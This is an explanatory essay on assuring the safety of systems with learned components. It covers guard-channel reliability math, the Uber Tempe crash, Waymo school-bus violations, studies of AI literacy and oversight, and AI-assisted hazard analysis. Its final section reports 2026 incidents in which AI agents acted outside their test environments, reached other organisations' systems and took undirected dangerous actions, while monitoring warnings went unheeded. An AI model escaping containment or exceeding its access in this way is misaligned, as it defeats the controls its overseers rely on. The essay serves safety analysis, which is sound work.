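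The target of one failure in a billion hours comes from aviation. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) explains it with a fleet of 100 aircraft that each fly 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in total. If the hazard analysis finds ten potentially catastrophic failures in each of ten systems, and engineers want to expect none of the hundred in the fleet's lifetime, each can occur at most about once in a billion hours.

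Even a large fleet of learned systems is far from producing that much evidence. Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 100 million miles by July 2025 and were adding about two million a week, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety agency. If they averaged 20 miles per hour, the 100 million miles took five million hours, or one six-hundredth of the three billion hours.

The National Academies contrast a leading classifier's 97.0% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image benchmark, with a required error rate of 10⁻⁹. The two figures measure different things, because the first is a share of test photographs, and a detector that examines ten images a second has 36,000 chances an hour to make a mistake. Engineers still have to build systems that meet the target, even though the learned parts can't meet it alone.

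Testing is much more useful for modest claims. Littlewood and Rushby consider it feasible for failure rates down to about one in 10,000 demands, where a demand is any occasion when the system has to act. Demonstrating that rate takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. The tests must present each kind of demand as often as it comes up in real operation, and the testers need a reliable way to tell whether the system responded correctly.

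The first condition is hard to meet for a learned component. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes such testing as established practice for conventional software but "still in its infancy" for machine learning. The paper's method estimates the chance that a classifier gets a randomly chosen input wrong. It combines a profile of how often different inputs occur in use with measurements of whether small changes to an input change the model's answer. A warehouse manager could help with the profile of the people detector's inputs, but only a specialist could make the measurements. So even an engineer who only wants a failure rate will probably need some help from someone who knows AI.

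### A guard simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby show how engineers can combine two modest claims into a strong one. In the early 1990s, one of the two researchers helped assess the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system ran about 100,000 lines of software, too many for anyone to claim it had no faults. The backup was much simpler and hard-wired, and either system could shut down the reactor.

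The complicated part, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand with probability p_A. The simple guard, B, has probability p_B of being imperfect. A perfect guard would never fail critically, however much it was used.

If A works, nobody gets hurt. If B is perfect, nobody gets hurt either. The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby then assume the worst, that an imperfect B fails every time A does, which gives

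P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B

Engineers can't normally multiply two failure rates, because a demand that causes one part to fail may also cause the other to fail. They can multiply here because p_B is the probability that B's design has a flaw, not the rate at which B fails. The flaw is present either on every demand or on none, so A's failure on a particular demand doesn't indicate whether B has one.

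Suppose the warehouse detector misses a person in one encounter in 1,000, and the engineers estimate a one in 100 chance that the scanner's design has a dangerous flaw. The robot then fails to stop in at most one encounter in 100,000. The team would need about 300,000 encounters without a failure to show this by testing the whole robot, but only about 3,000 to show that the detector misses no more than one in 1,000. The rest of the evidence comes from analysing the scanner.

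The calculation does not depend on why the detector misses people. An engineer who knew nothing about the detector could set p_A to 1, but could then claim only that the robot fails in at most one encounter in 100. Measuring the detector's failure rate makes the claim a thousand times stronger.

The result holds only if B is simple enough for a claim of perfection to be believable, and one failure in its final testing disproves that claim. This rules out a neural network that gets even a few test images wrong. The formula also leaves out hardware breakdowns, which engineers have to account for separately.

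A less obvious problem is that nobody knows p_A and p_B exactly. Assessors have to estimate them, and their estimates may be linked. If A fails in testing, for instance, they may begin to suspect that the developers misunderstood a requirement, which B would share. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, return to this difficulty. Littlewood and Rushby deal with it by adding a term C for causes that could defeat both parts at once:

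P(system fails on a demand) ≤ C + p_A × p_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, which is also the limit UK nuclear guidance recommends for claims about common causes. With the warehouse figures, the total is about 2 in 100,000. Improving both parts until p_A and p_B are 10⁻⁴ reduces the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total is still about 10⁻⁵. The engineers would then do better to look for shared causes, such as dust.

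*Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) builds on the same bound without relying on a single figure for C. Its rule is to multiply the two claimed limits and add the doubts about them. An assessor who is 95% sure that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that p_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85% sure that the system's failure probability is below 10⁻⁸, which leaves up to 15% doubt, a lot for a system that could kill someone.

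The hardest condition to meet in the warehouse is that B, the scanner, must be perfect at preventing the harm. The scanner can't detect someone leaning out from a shelf above its plane. If the requirement is that the robot never hits a person, the scanner is certainly imperfect, p_B is 1, and the bound is no better than the detector's failure rate. The detector is the only protection for people who lean out, and it may miss them much more often than it misses people on average. An engineer can find this gap by thinking about the scanner and the warehouse, but must know how the detector fails in order to decide how fast the robot may go near the shelves.

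### False alarms

A guard can also cause trouble by acting when it shouldn't. Littlewood and Rushby include this in their calculation of risk by multiplying the rate of each kind of needless activation by the harm it causes and adding the result to the total. A guard has many more opportunities to activate needlessly than to miss a danger, because needless activations don't require a real danger to be present.

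Designers who worry about false alarms may weaken a guard until it no longer works. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the transfer of fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever one appeared healthier. The computer in use gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps.

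A separate device monitored the fuel levels and could warn of a low tank. The aircraft's warning computer ignored that device unless both fuel computers had failed, and its own test did not show that both had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms, because the fuel computers had better data. The investigators recommended letting the separate device trigger the warning at any time.

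That system had no learned component. But uncertain perception makes the same temptation stronger, because a camera system that raises many false alarms gives its designers a good reason to delay or override the safeguard.

### When the guard is also a learned component

To protect people who lean out from the shelves, the manufacturer might add a second camera with a different learned detector and let either detector stop the robot. Neither detector is simple enough to be perfect, so the engineers must again combine two failure rates.

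Software engineers faced this problem in the 1980s, when some hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested that assumption with programs that different people had written separately to do the same job. The programs failed together more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Rushby cite a series of careful experiments that reached the same conclusion, and explain that some demands are harder than others. If one program fails, the demand was probably a hard one, so the other program is more likely to have failed too.

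A second program can still help. Knight and Leveson also found that the average benefit could be considerable, and Airbus flight control systems have used different programs side by side for many years, apparently without a critical failure in the functions they share. But engineers can't tell from an average how much a second program will help in a particular system.

In the warehouse, suppose 1% of encounters are hard, perhaps because the person is crouching in poor light. With invented figures, the two detectors might perform like this:

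| Kind of encounter | Share of encounters | First detector misses | Second detector misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 1% | 9% | 5% | 0.45% |
| Other | 99% | 0.01% | 0.005% | 0.0000005% |

The last column assumes that the detectors fail independently within each row. Overall, the first misses about one person in 1,000 and the second about 5.5 in 10,000. An engineer who had only these averages and assumed independence would multiply them and expect both to miss in about 5.5 encounters in 10 million. The true figure is

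0.01 × 0.09 × 0.05 + 0.99 × 0.0001 × 0.00005 ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁵

or about 4.5 in 100,000, which is some 82 times worse. Almost all the joint misses happen in the hard 1% of encounters. Littlewood and Rushby give the general formula:

P(both fail) = p₁ × p₂ + Cov(θ₁, θ₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two parts' average failure rates, and θ₁ and θ₂ are their chances of failing on each kind of demand. The covariance measures how much those chances rise and fall together. In this example, it accounts for about 99% of the joint misses.

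The covariance can also be negative. Suppose the second detector uses a thermal camera, which doesn't need light, and its hard 1% of encounters doesn't overlap with the first detector's, perhaps because it involves people in heavy insulated clothing. With the same average miss rates as before, both detectors would miss in only about one encounter in 10 million. Two detectors with the same weakness would both miss 450 times as often, and the difference comes entirely from choosing a second detector that fails in different situations.

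An engineer can suspect the problem without being an AI specialist. Safety engineers routinely look for common causes of failure, and would ask whether the two cameras share a power supply, a mounting or a light source. They might not ask whether both suppliers started from the same freely available network, trained on the same photographs, or ended up with detectors that rely on high-visibility vests. Someone with working AI knowledge would ask this and request both detectors' results on the same encounters, separated by posture and lighting. It may take a specialist to find a shortcut that the detectors share before it causes both to miss the same person.

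The team would also need far fewer test encounters if it knew where the hard cases were. It would need about 67,000 randomly chosen encounters to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one joint miss, but about 670 if it tested only crouching people in poor light.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Real accidents show which kind of knowledge was missing when safeguards failed. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from the car's own records. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) includes this sequence:

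| Seconds before impact | The car's software |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detects the woman by radar and classifies her as a vehicle, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object and assumes she is stationary |
| 4.2 | Reclassifies her as a vehicle, again stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in its path and plans to steer around her |
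| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was steadily crossing the road. Its design didn't account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

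The car had enough room to stop for much of this time. Uber had limited how hard the software could brake and how quickly the braking could build up. Within those limits, a car travelling at about 20 metres per second needs roughly 42 metres to stop. The woman was about 74 metres from the car 3.9 seconds before impact, and about 48 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle.

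By the time the software recognised an emergency, it could no longer stop the car within its limits. It then waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. The car covered nearly 19 metres in that second, and the operator received no warning when the delay began. The software still didn't brake hard afterwards, because Uber had not designed it to do so when braking would only make a crash less severe.

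The operator was supposed to be the main safeguard in an emergency. She had been looking down towards her phone for most of the last six seconds, and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also blamed other factors, including Uber's inadequate supervision of its operators and inadequate risk assessment.

Uber had switched off another safeguard in the car, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, because both companies considered it incompatible with Uber's system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

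Volvo ran the simulation itself and assumed that its sensors worked ideally, so the real system might have done worse. Volvo's system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, more than four seconds after Uber's software first detected the woman. Even braking that late, a second system could probably have saved her, and Uber could have left it switched on without knowing why its own software failed to classify her correctly.

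### Driverless taxis and school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo taxi passed a stopped bus. The agency thought similar incidents had probably happened before, given how far the fleet had driven.

By 24 November, the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations, according to an email in which Topka of NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had a fix (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The district wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. This safeguard required no knowledge of AI, though it would have left Waymo without customers at busy times of day.

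Waymo chose a software update and, in December, a recall of about 3,000 vehicles. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which records the company's account, describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus and then drove on while its signals were still active. The software had evidently responded to the buses at first, so a more accurate bus detector might not have helped in these cases.

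The violations continued after the update. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that Austin's count had reached 23 by late January, while Waymo's safety chief said its cars safely handled thousands of encounters with school buses every week.

The best-documented incident happened on 12 January 2026. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past with the bus's stop arms still out. Five other vehicles, apparently driven by people, also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

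The assistant was a safeguard against the car's uncertainty, but made the outcome worse. Engineers could have found this risk in a hazard analysis without considering the AI, by asking what would happen if the assistant gave the wrong answer. Choosing a remedy is harder, because if the car refuses to move whenever its cameras still detect an extended stop arm, a false detection could leave it blocking the road. To decide whether to trust the cameras or the assistant, engineers have to know how often each is wrong and in what circumstances.

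The incident also shows why testers need a reliable way to judge each result. Testers who treated the assistant's answer as correct would log the decision to drive on as proper, even though the cameras on the bus recorded a violation.

Frequent failures are at least quick to measure. If cars wrongly passed one bus in 1,000 (an invented figure), about 3,000 encounters without a violation would show with 95% confidence that an update had brought the rate below that. With thousands of encounters a week, this need not take long. NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's update was adequate, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the update was fully installed, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

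Another Waymo recall, in May 2026, also concerned how the car responded to something it had detected. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane they couldn't safely drive through.

### Sorting the causes

A safety engineer with no special knowledge of AI could have seen some of these problems, but others depended on how the learned parts behaved. The division below relies on hindsight, and it is less certain for Waymo because investigators have not finished.

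| Problem | Could ordinary safety engineering have caught it? | What AI knowledge would have added |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: the classification kept changing | Only by testing the software in similar situations | An expectation that this would happen, and a way to measure how often |
| Uber: each change erased the woman's tracking history | Yes, once someone knew the classifications were unstable | The warning that they were |
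| Uber: no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk | Yes | Little |
| Uber: braking delayed for one second | Yes | A way to reduce the false alarms that led to the delay |
| Uber: Volvo's emergency braking switched off | Yes | Little |
| Uber: an inattentive operator as the main safeguard | Yes | Little |
| Waymo: cars set off again while a bus's signals were active | Yes, as a hazard to test for | Possibly the reason, which investigators have not established |
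| Waymo: one wrong answer from an assistant sent a car past a bus | Yes | The camera's error rate, to decide which to trust |
| Waymo: cars slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes | Yes | How reliably the cars detect deep water |

Ordinary safety engineering could have caught most of the list, which fits Bloomfield and Rushby's view that accidents usually start with a missed hazard or a wrong requirement. Uber had enough AI expertise to build an automated driving system, but the NTSB found that its self-driving division lacked staff with a background in safety management. A few experienced safety engineers would probably have helped that division more than additional AI expertise.

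However, a handful of cases can't show how often each kind of knowledge is missing. Accident investigators are also trained to look for failures in design and management, and they may find fewer problems inside a model because those are harder to see.

Safety engineers who knew nothing about AI would also have had trouble with Uber's one-second delay. They could have insisted on removing it, but the car might then have braked hard for hazards that didn't exist. In the 18 months before the crash, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's test cars 25 times. The NTSB doesn't attribute those collisions to needless braking, but they show that stopping suddenly on a public road is dangerous too. To make the car brake promptly without causing more rear-end collisions, someone had to find out when and why the software raised false alarms.

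## Whether AI knowledge makes people better at finding hazards and overseeing systems

Researchers have tested parts of the expectation that people who know AI would be better at working out when and why software like Uber's raises false alarms. They have compared people with and without AI training, given data scientists faulty models to examine, and shown safety engineering methods to people who work on AI. None of these studies compared safety engineers who know AI with safety engineers who don't, a comparison that would settle most of the dispute. Their results are mixed, and some cast doubt on the idea that a course in machine learning will make engineers more careful.

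### Faith in numbers

Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, asked 179 people to imagine they were space explorers trapped under a dome. Three robots tried to fetch them food across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots took the same actions and differed only in what they displayed. One gave reasons in plain English, one announced each action without a reason, and one printed a column of unlabelled numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much each possible action was worth, but nobody told the participants that.

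Ninety-six participants were students on an AI course at an American university who had already taken exams on this kind of learning algorithm. The other 83 were online workers of similar age and education, and the researchers screened out anyone who knew programming or AI. Everyone watched each robot succeed once and fail once, then ranked the three robots on intelligence, understandability, friendliness, how much confidence they inspired and whether they deserved a second chance.

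Both groups generally preferred the robot that gave reasons, but the AI students were more favourable to the one that printed numbers. Over all five rankings, their odds of placing it higher were 2.15 times those of the online workers. The students rated it more intelligent than the robot that announced its actions, even though they found it harder to understand. One student said they did not understand its method but could see that it used "some mathematical calculations". Others thought the numbers would help them debug it. Some online workers also took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they couldn't understand them.

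Ehsan and colleagues call the students' faith in the numbers unwarranted, which is a little too harsh. A few students worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number, and those values would help someone repairing the robot more than the statement "I will stand still." But nobody can tell from the numbers why one action came to be rated above another, and many students valued them for a diagnosis they only imagined making. An engineer who has taken one AI course could likewise trust a supplier's test report too much because it is full of precise figures.

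The study measured opinions, not whether people could find faults. The researchers also didn't randomly assign people to learn about AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they already used AI.

AI knowledge can also help people interpret numbers more carefully. Ehsan and colleagues cite earlier fieldwork in which business analysts treated a model's accuracy score as a measure of its overall performance, while data scientists considered the kinds of error behind it. The warehouse needs someone who considers the kinds of error, because failing to detect a person is much worse than stopping unnecessarily.

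### Faults that data scientists missed

People who build models for a living should be the best placed to find faults in one. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists and machine learning practitioners at a large technology company a model trained on 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant got a tutorial and one of two popular tools that show how much each input, such as age or education, contributes to a prediction.

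The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at 38. Participants noticed an average of 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as noticing. Ten participants doubted that a model from 1994 would work on current data. Only four noticed the problem with the ages, and one noticed that the data listed the same kind of employer under three names.

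They still rated their confidence in understanding the tools' charts at 5.6 out of 7. One looked at the jump at 38 and said, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. About half of them saw charts on which the researchers had swapped the labels, so the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These people had less confidence in the model, as they should have, but few mentioned any suspicion. They also rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. Only 18.3% of all participants gave it a low rating for readiness. The researchers did report, however, that more experienced data scientists were less inclined to deploy a suspicious model.

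Neither part of the study included people without AI knowledge, who would probably have found even fewer of the problems, so the study doesn't show that the knowledge is useless. It does suggest that a specialist's report of no problems is weaker evidence than it looks. Kaur (2024) cites several other studies in which both practitioners and lay users misused such tools or trusted them too much. If the supplier of the people detector says it examined the network and found no shortcuts, the safety engineer could ask the supplier to plant a few known faults in a copy and report how many its examiners catch. The engineer wouldn't need specialist knowledge to understand the answer.

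### Judging one's own performance

A person who oversees an AI system also has to notice when their own judgement is poor. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants overestimated their scores by four points, and those with higher AI literacy judged themselves less accurately. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* describes two experiments with about 500 people in total, and says the researchers promised extra pay for accurate self-assessment.

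How much this matters depends on how "AI literacy" is measured. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students' ratings of their own competence did not predict how they used a language model in a science task or how well they did. A workshop improved how they used it but barely changed their ratings. A self-rating questionnaire may therefore identify confident people rather than knowledgeable ones. An employer would probably learn more from watching engineers question a model's answer than from asking them how well they understand AI.

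### From students to safety engineers

Ehsan's students were partway through one undergraduate AI course, which is about as much training as an employer might give a safety engineer, so their results are perhaps the most relevant of these. But the students were no older than 25, spent about half an hour on the task, and had nothing at stake. Safety engineers have months, colleagues who check their work, and a professional habit of asking how things go wrong, although the safety analysis of the Therac-25 showed that this habit has limits.

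The results would fit a pattern in which a little AI knowledge raises people's confidence faster than their skill, and long experience makes them more sceptical again. This is only a guess, because the studies measured different things in different people. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that earlier research linked educational background to trust in AI explanations, but describes the understanding of such links as limited.

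### AI practitioners try safety engineering methods

People who already know AI may need only a safety engineer's methods to find hazards well. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 people from six companies. The interviewees' work involved the social and ethical risks of machine learning, such as unfair treatment. Most were researchers, advisers or managers, and only two were engineers. The interviewer introduced two safety engineering methods, spending about five minutes explaining each and ten minutes discussing it.

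One was STPA, which looks for commands that would be unsafe. The other was failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which starts from the parts of a system or the steps of a process. For each part, analysts list what it does, how it could fail, what would follow, what could cause the failure and how anyone would detect it. They then give three scores from 1 to 10 and multiply them:

risk priority number = severity × likelihood × difficulty of detection

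With invented scores, the warehouse detector's failure to see a kneeling worker might get 9 × 4 × 7 = 252 and a flat battery 2 × 5 × 1 = 10, so the team would deal with the detector first.

The participants liked the structure both methods offered, and they were good at naming failures. One gave the example of a chatbot that gives worse answers to people from poorer postcodes. But they doubted they could name all the failures, and they had trouble scoring them. One researcher said that for some concerns you can't tell whether the likelihood is 10% or 90%. Another said it was very difficult to get people who work on machine learning to write down a model of the entire system, which a safety engineer would want near the start. Several found it hard to divide a large model into functions, because nobody can point to the part of the network that performs each one.

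People's training also affected the remedies they preferred. Engineers often wanted to retrain the model, build new data sets or filter its outputs, while ethicists, social scientists and designers tended to favour policies, changes to the interface and education. One computer scientist recognised this tendency and said they deferred to others when an algorithm couldn't solve the problem. If the same tendency holds in a warehouse, a team of only AI specialists might spend months improving the detector before considering a physical barrier such as a fence.

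The participants gave only first impressions, because nobody carried out a full analysis. They expected the methods to fit poorly with their companies' habits. A product manager said firms would need to hire "an entirely new type of person". Rismani and colleagues also describe a smaller study by Martelaro and colleagues, who interviewed eight people and concluded that existing hazard analysis tools cannot readily support machine learning systems. Part of the difficulty was that teams underestimated the work a robust system takes.

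Borg and colleagues' staff also needed training to evaluate object detection. That is one team's experience, but together with the interviews it suggests that each side finds the other's routine work harder than it looks.

### Language models in hazard analysis

Engineers who lack AI knowledge can now ask an AI for it, and developers who have never done a hazard analysis can ask an AI for help with one. Safety researchers took an early interest in using AI to analyse safety. In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) counted papers from 2015 to 2020 in selected safety journals and conferences. They found 51 that used machine learning to analyse safety, and only 15 about the safety of systems that contain machine learning.

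Language models have made the idea much more attractive commercially. Umair Siddique, an independent researcher, writes in *The Competence Shadow* that some vendors and consultants promise to cut the effort of certification by 60 to 80 percent. The research he summarises is less impressive:

| Study, as Siddique summarises it | Result |
|---|---|
| Diemert and Weber (2023) | 64% of a language model's responses in a hazard analysis contained useful information |
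| Charalampidou and colleagues | Experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed |
| Qi and colleagues (2025) | Between 19% and 37% of the scenarios from four models were valid |
| Collier and colleagues (2025) | Models did adequately at thinking up hazards but struggled to put figures on risk |

Qi and colleagues used HAZOP, a method from the process industries in which analysts ask what would happen if a flow, pressure or temperature were too high, too low or reversed. All these results are out of date because developers have since replaced the models with much stronger ones, which may do considerably better.

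The first three figures also don't show how many of the system's hazards the model found, which is what a safety engineer most needs to know. They measure only how much of the model's output is good, so a list of ten sensible hazards would score 100% even if the system had fifty. Siddique argues that nobody can confirm before a system enters service that its hazard analysis is complete, because some failures are discovered only through incidents.

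An incomplete list could do harm if engineers search less hard for the hazards it omits, and evidence from other kinds of work suggests that they might. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research in which people who received complete solutions from AI moved from creating to checking, and then accepted plausible results more readily unless something made them criticise their own work. Siddique cites a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, in which AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks the AI was not good at.

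### Siddique's model of who goes first

Siddique divides a safety engineer's competence into five dimensions. Domain knowledge covers how the machine works and how failures spread through it. Standards expertise covers the rules and the approval process. Operational experience comes from investigating real failures. Contextual understanding means recognising that the same failure can be worse in one place than in another. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm, for example, is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of somebody with dementia. Judgement is the ability to estimate risks, which people develop by learning whether their earlier estimates were right.

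He thinks language models excel at work that depends on standards and documents, and doubts that better access to information would give them experience, context or judgement. Knowledge of AI is not one of his five dimensions. For the warehouse robot, it would presumably count as domain knowledge. An assistant could plausibly supply some of it, because written explanations of distribution shift and calibration are easy to find. But it couldn't provide the rate at which this detector misses people in this loading bay unless somebody had measured it.

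Siddique's main concern is how an AI's list affects the engineer who reads it. He describes four ways in which seeing the list first narrows the engineer's own search, and gives each a number for the sake of an example:

| What happens when the AI goes first | What remains in his example |
|---|---|
| The engineer thinks of hazards similar to those on the list | 80% of the possible hazards are still within reach |
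| The engineer spends most of the effort checking the list | 30% of the effort goes into looking for other hazards |
| The engineer doubts any hazard the AI didn't mention | 70% of such hazards stay in the analysis |
| Managers shorten the schedule because the AI was so quick | 60% of the time is left |

Suppose a system has 100 hazards, of which an engineer working alone would find 85 and an AI would find 65. If the AI's list had no effect on the engineer, the engineer would find 85% of the 35 that the AI missed, and together they would find about 95. In Siddique's model, the four effects multiply, so the engineer keeps only 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about a tenth, of the ability to find new hazards. The share of hazards found is then

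0.65 + 0.35 × 0.85 × 0.10 ≈ 0.68

The engineer has added three hazards to the AI's 65, and the result is 17 percentage points worse than the engineer's work without AI.

If the engineer goes first and then asks the AI what is missing, the engineer's 85 hazards are safe. The AI can look for the other 15, though the engineer's list narrows its search to 70% of its usual ability, and the engineer accepts 70% of what it finds:

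0.85 + 0.15 × 0.65 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.90

The same engineer and the same AI therefore find 68% or 90% of the hazards, depending on the order. All these numbers are illustrative. Siddique chose them to be plausible given research on how people rely on automation, and says nobody has measured them in safety engineering. Siddique also assumes in the model that the effects multiply, so the example can't be evidence that they do.

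The comparison is also biased towards having the engineer go first. Siddique cuts the available time by 40% when the AI goes first but not when the engineer does, although he says managers can shorten the engineer's phase too. If he made the same cut in both cases, the engineer would find only 51 hazards alone and the AI would raise the total to about 67, slightly fewer than with the AI first. If he cut neither, the totals would be about 90 with the engineer first and 70 with the AI first. So in his model, putting the engineer first uncovers more hazards only if managers leave enough time to do the work properly.

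In a third arrangement in the model, three engineers and the AI work separately before a lead analyst combines their lists. This finds 88% of the hazards, because Siddique assumes that everyone shares blind spots covering the other 12%. He doesn't apply that assumption to the engineer who goes first, who couldn't reach 90% if he did. The gap between 88% and 90% therefore doesn't show that either arrangement is better.

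The model also leaves out false hazards. If most of an AI's scenarios are invalid, as Qi and colleagues found with older AI models, an engineer has to spend time rejecting them, so putting the AI first could be even worse than in the example.

By Siddique's formula, letting the AI go first does no harm once the AI can find about 84% of the hazards by itself. (He gives the threshold as 74%, but at that level his formula gives a total of only 76%, well below the engineer's 85%.) A team can't easily tell whether a model has reached 84%, because that would require a complete list of hazards. Testing the model on an older system with a well-known accident record would help less than it seems, because its training data may include the accident reports.

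Until somebody measures these effects, engineers can take the easy precaution of writing their own list of hazards before opening the AI's, and keep a dated copy so it can be checked later. Siddique points out that two hazard analyses can look identical on paper when one reflects an engineer's own thinking and the other is an AI's list that somebody tidied up. He wants assessors to ask which it was. He also calls for controlled studies in which safety engineers carry out hazard analyses under each arrangement, while researchers record how they divide their effort and what they find independently. If those researchers also tested how much each engineer knew about AI, they could make the comparison that isn't possible with the studies of students and data scientists.

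## Whether general-purpose AI agents change the answer

Almost all the evidence so far concerns parts or machines with one purpose, such as detecting people or driving a car. A general-purpose AI agent might use the same model to write software and to order spare parts. The case for controlling AI from outside depends on engineers knowing which harms to prevent and being able to detect them before they happen, and both are much harder with an agent.

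### From perception to agents

Bloomfield and Rushby place AI systems on a scale from "AI just does perception" to "AI does everything", according to how much of the system is AI and how much is conventional engineering. They observe that as the share of AI grows, developers rely more on making the AI itself trustworthy. They distinguish four kinds of present-day system along the scale, and the warehouse could have one of each:

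| Kind of system | Warehouse example | What limits the list of hazards | How to tell if an output is right | What can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI perceives, and conventional engineering does most of the rest | The robot's people detector | The robot's speed, load and surroundings | See whether a person was there | A laser scanner, for anyone in its plane |
| AI developed for one purpose | A scheduler that assigns loads to robots | The scheduler's purpose | Compare the schedule with written rules | A short conventional program |
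| A product built around a general language model | The technicians' maintenance assistant | The purpose, plus the model's general faults | Look up settings in the manual, and ask an expert about the rest | Conventional software for settings, probably another AI for advice |
| A general model that can act | An agent with email, a purchasing account and access to the robots' software | Only what the agent can reach | Often only by waiting for the results | Limits on access, and probably another AI |

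A simple guard isn't possible for the maintenance assistant. A short program can check that the scheduler never sends two robots down a narrow aisle at once, but it can't check whether the assistant's advice about a strange noise is sound. If another language model evaluates the advice, the guard is about as complicated as the assistant. Nobody can then plausibly claim that the guard is free of flaws, as the calculation for simple guards required.

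With the agent, engineers also no longer have a known correct answer to test against. If the manager asks it to reduce downtime, it could order parts, change the service intervals or rewrite a diagnostic program. Nobody can specify in advance which of these would be right, and the manager may not find out for months whether the agent chose correctly.

The purpose no longer limits the hazards either, because "reduce downtime" rules out very little. But engineers can limit them by restricting the agent's access. If the agent can read but not change the robots' software, and needs approval to spend more than £500, an engineer can work out most of the worst cases from those permissions. A working knowledge of AI is enough for this, as it was for the maintenance assistant. The company that deploys the agent has to do this analysis, because the model's maker doesn't know where people will use it.

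### What the developers' reviews found wanting

Limits on access work only if the agent can't get around them. In several incidents in 2026, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their test environments and reached other organisations' systems. In 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby expected the most urgent harms to come from fairly capable AI acting together with people, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes dangerous actions "that no human directed".

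The companies' reviews found weaknesses in several fields, only one of which was machine learning. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* groups the company's remedies under security and containment, monitoring, alignment, and incident response. Of these, only alignment is mainly a job for people who train models.

OpenAI also found that one of its teams had noticed some of the agents' behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July did not see its significance. A monitoring tool had raised an alert on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). This resembles the dusty loading bay, where each person knew one fact and nobody put the facts together. OpenAI had plenty of AI specialists, so hiring more would probably not have fixed the problem.

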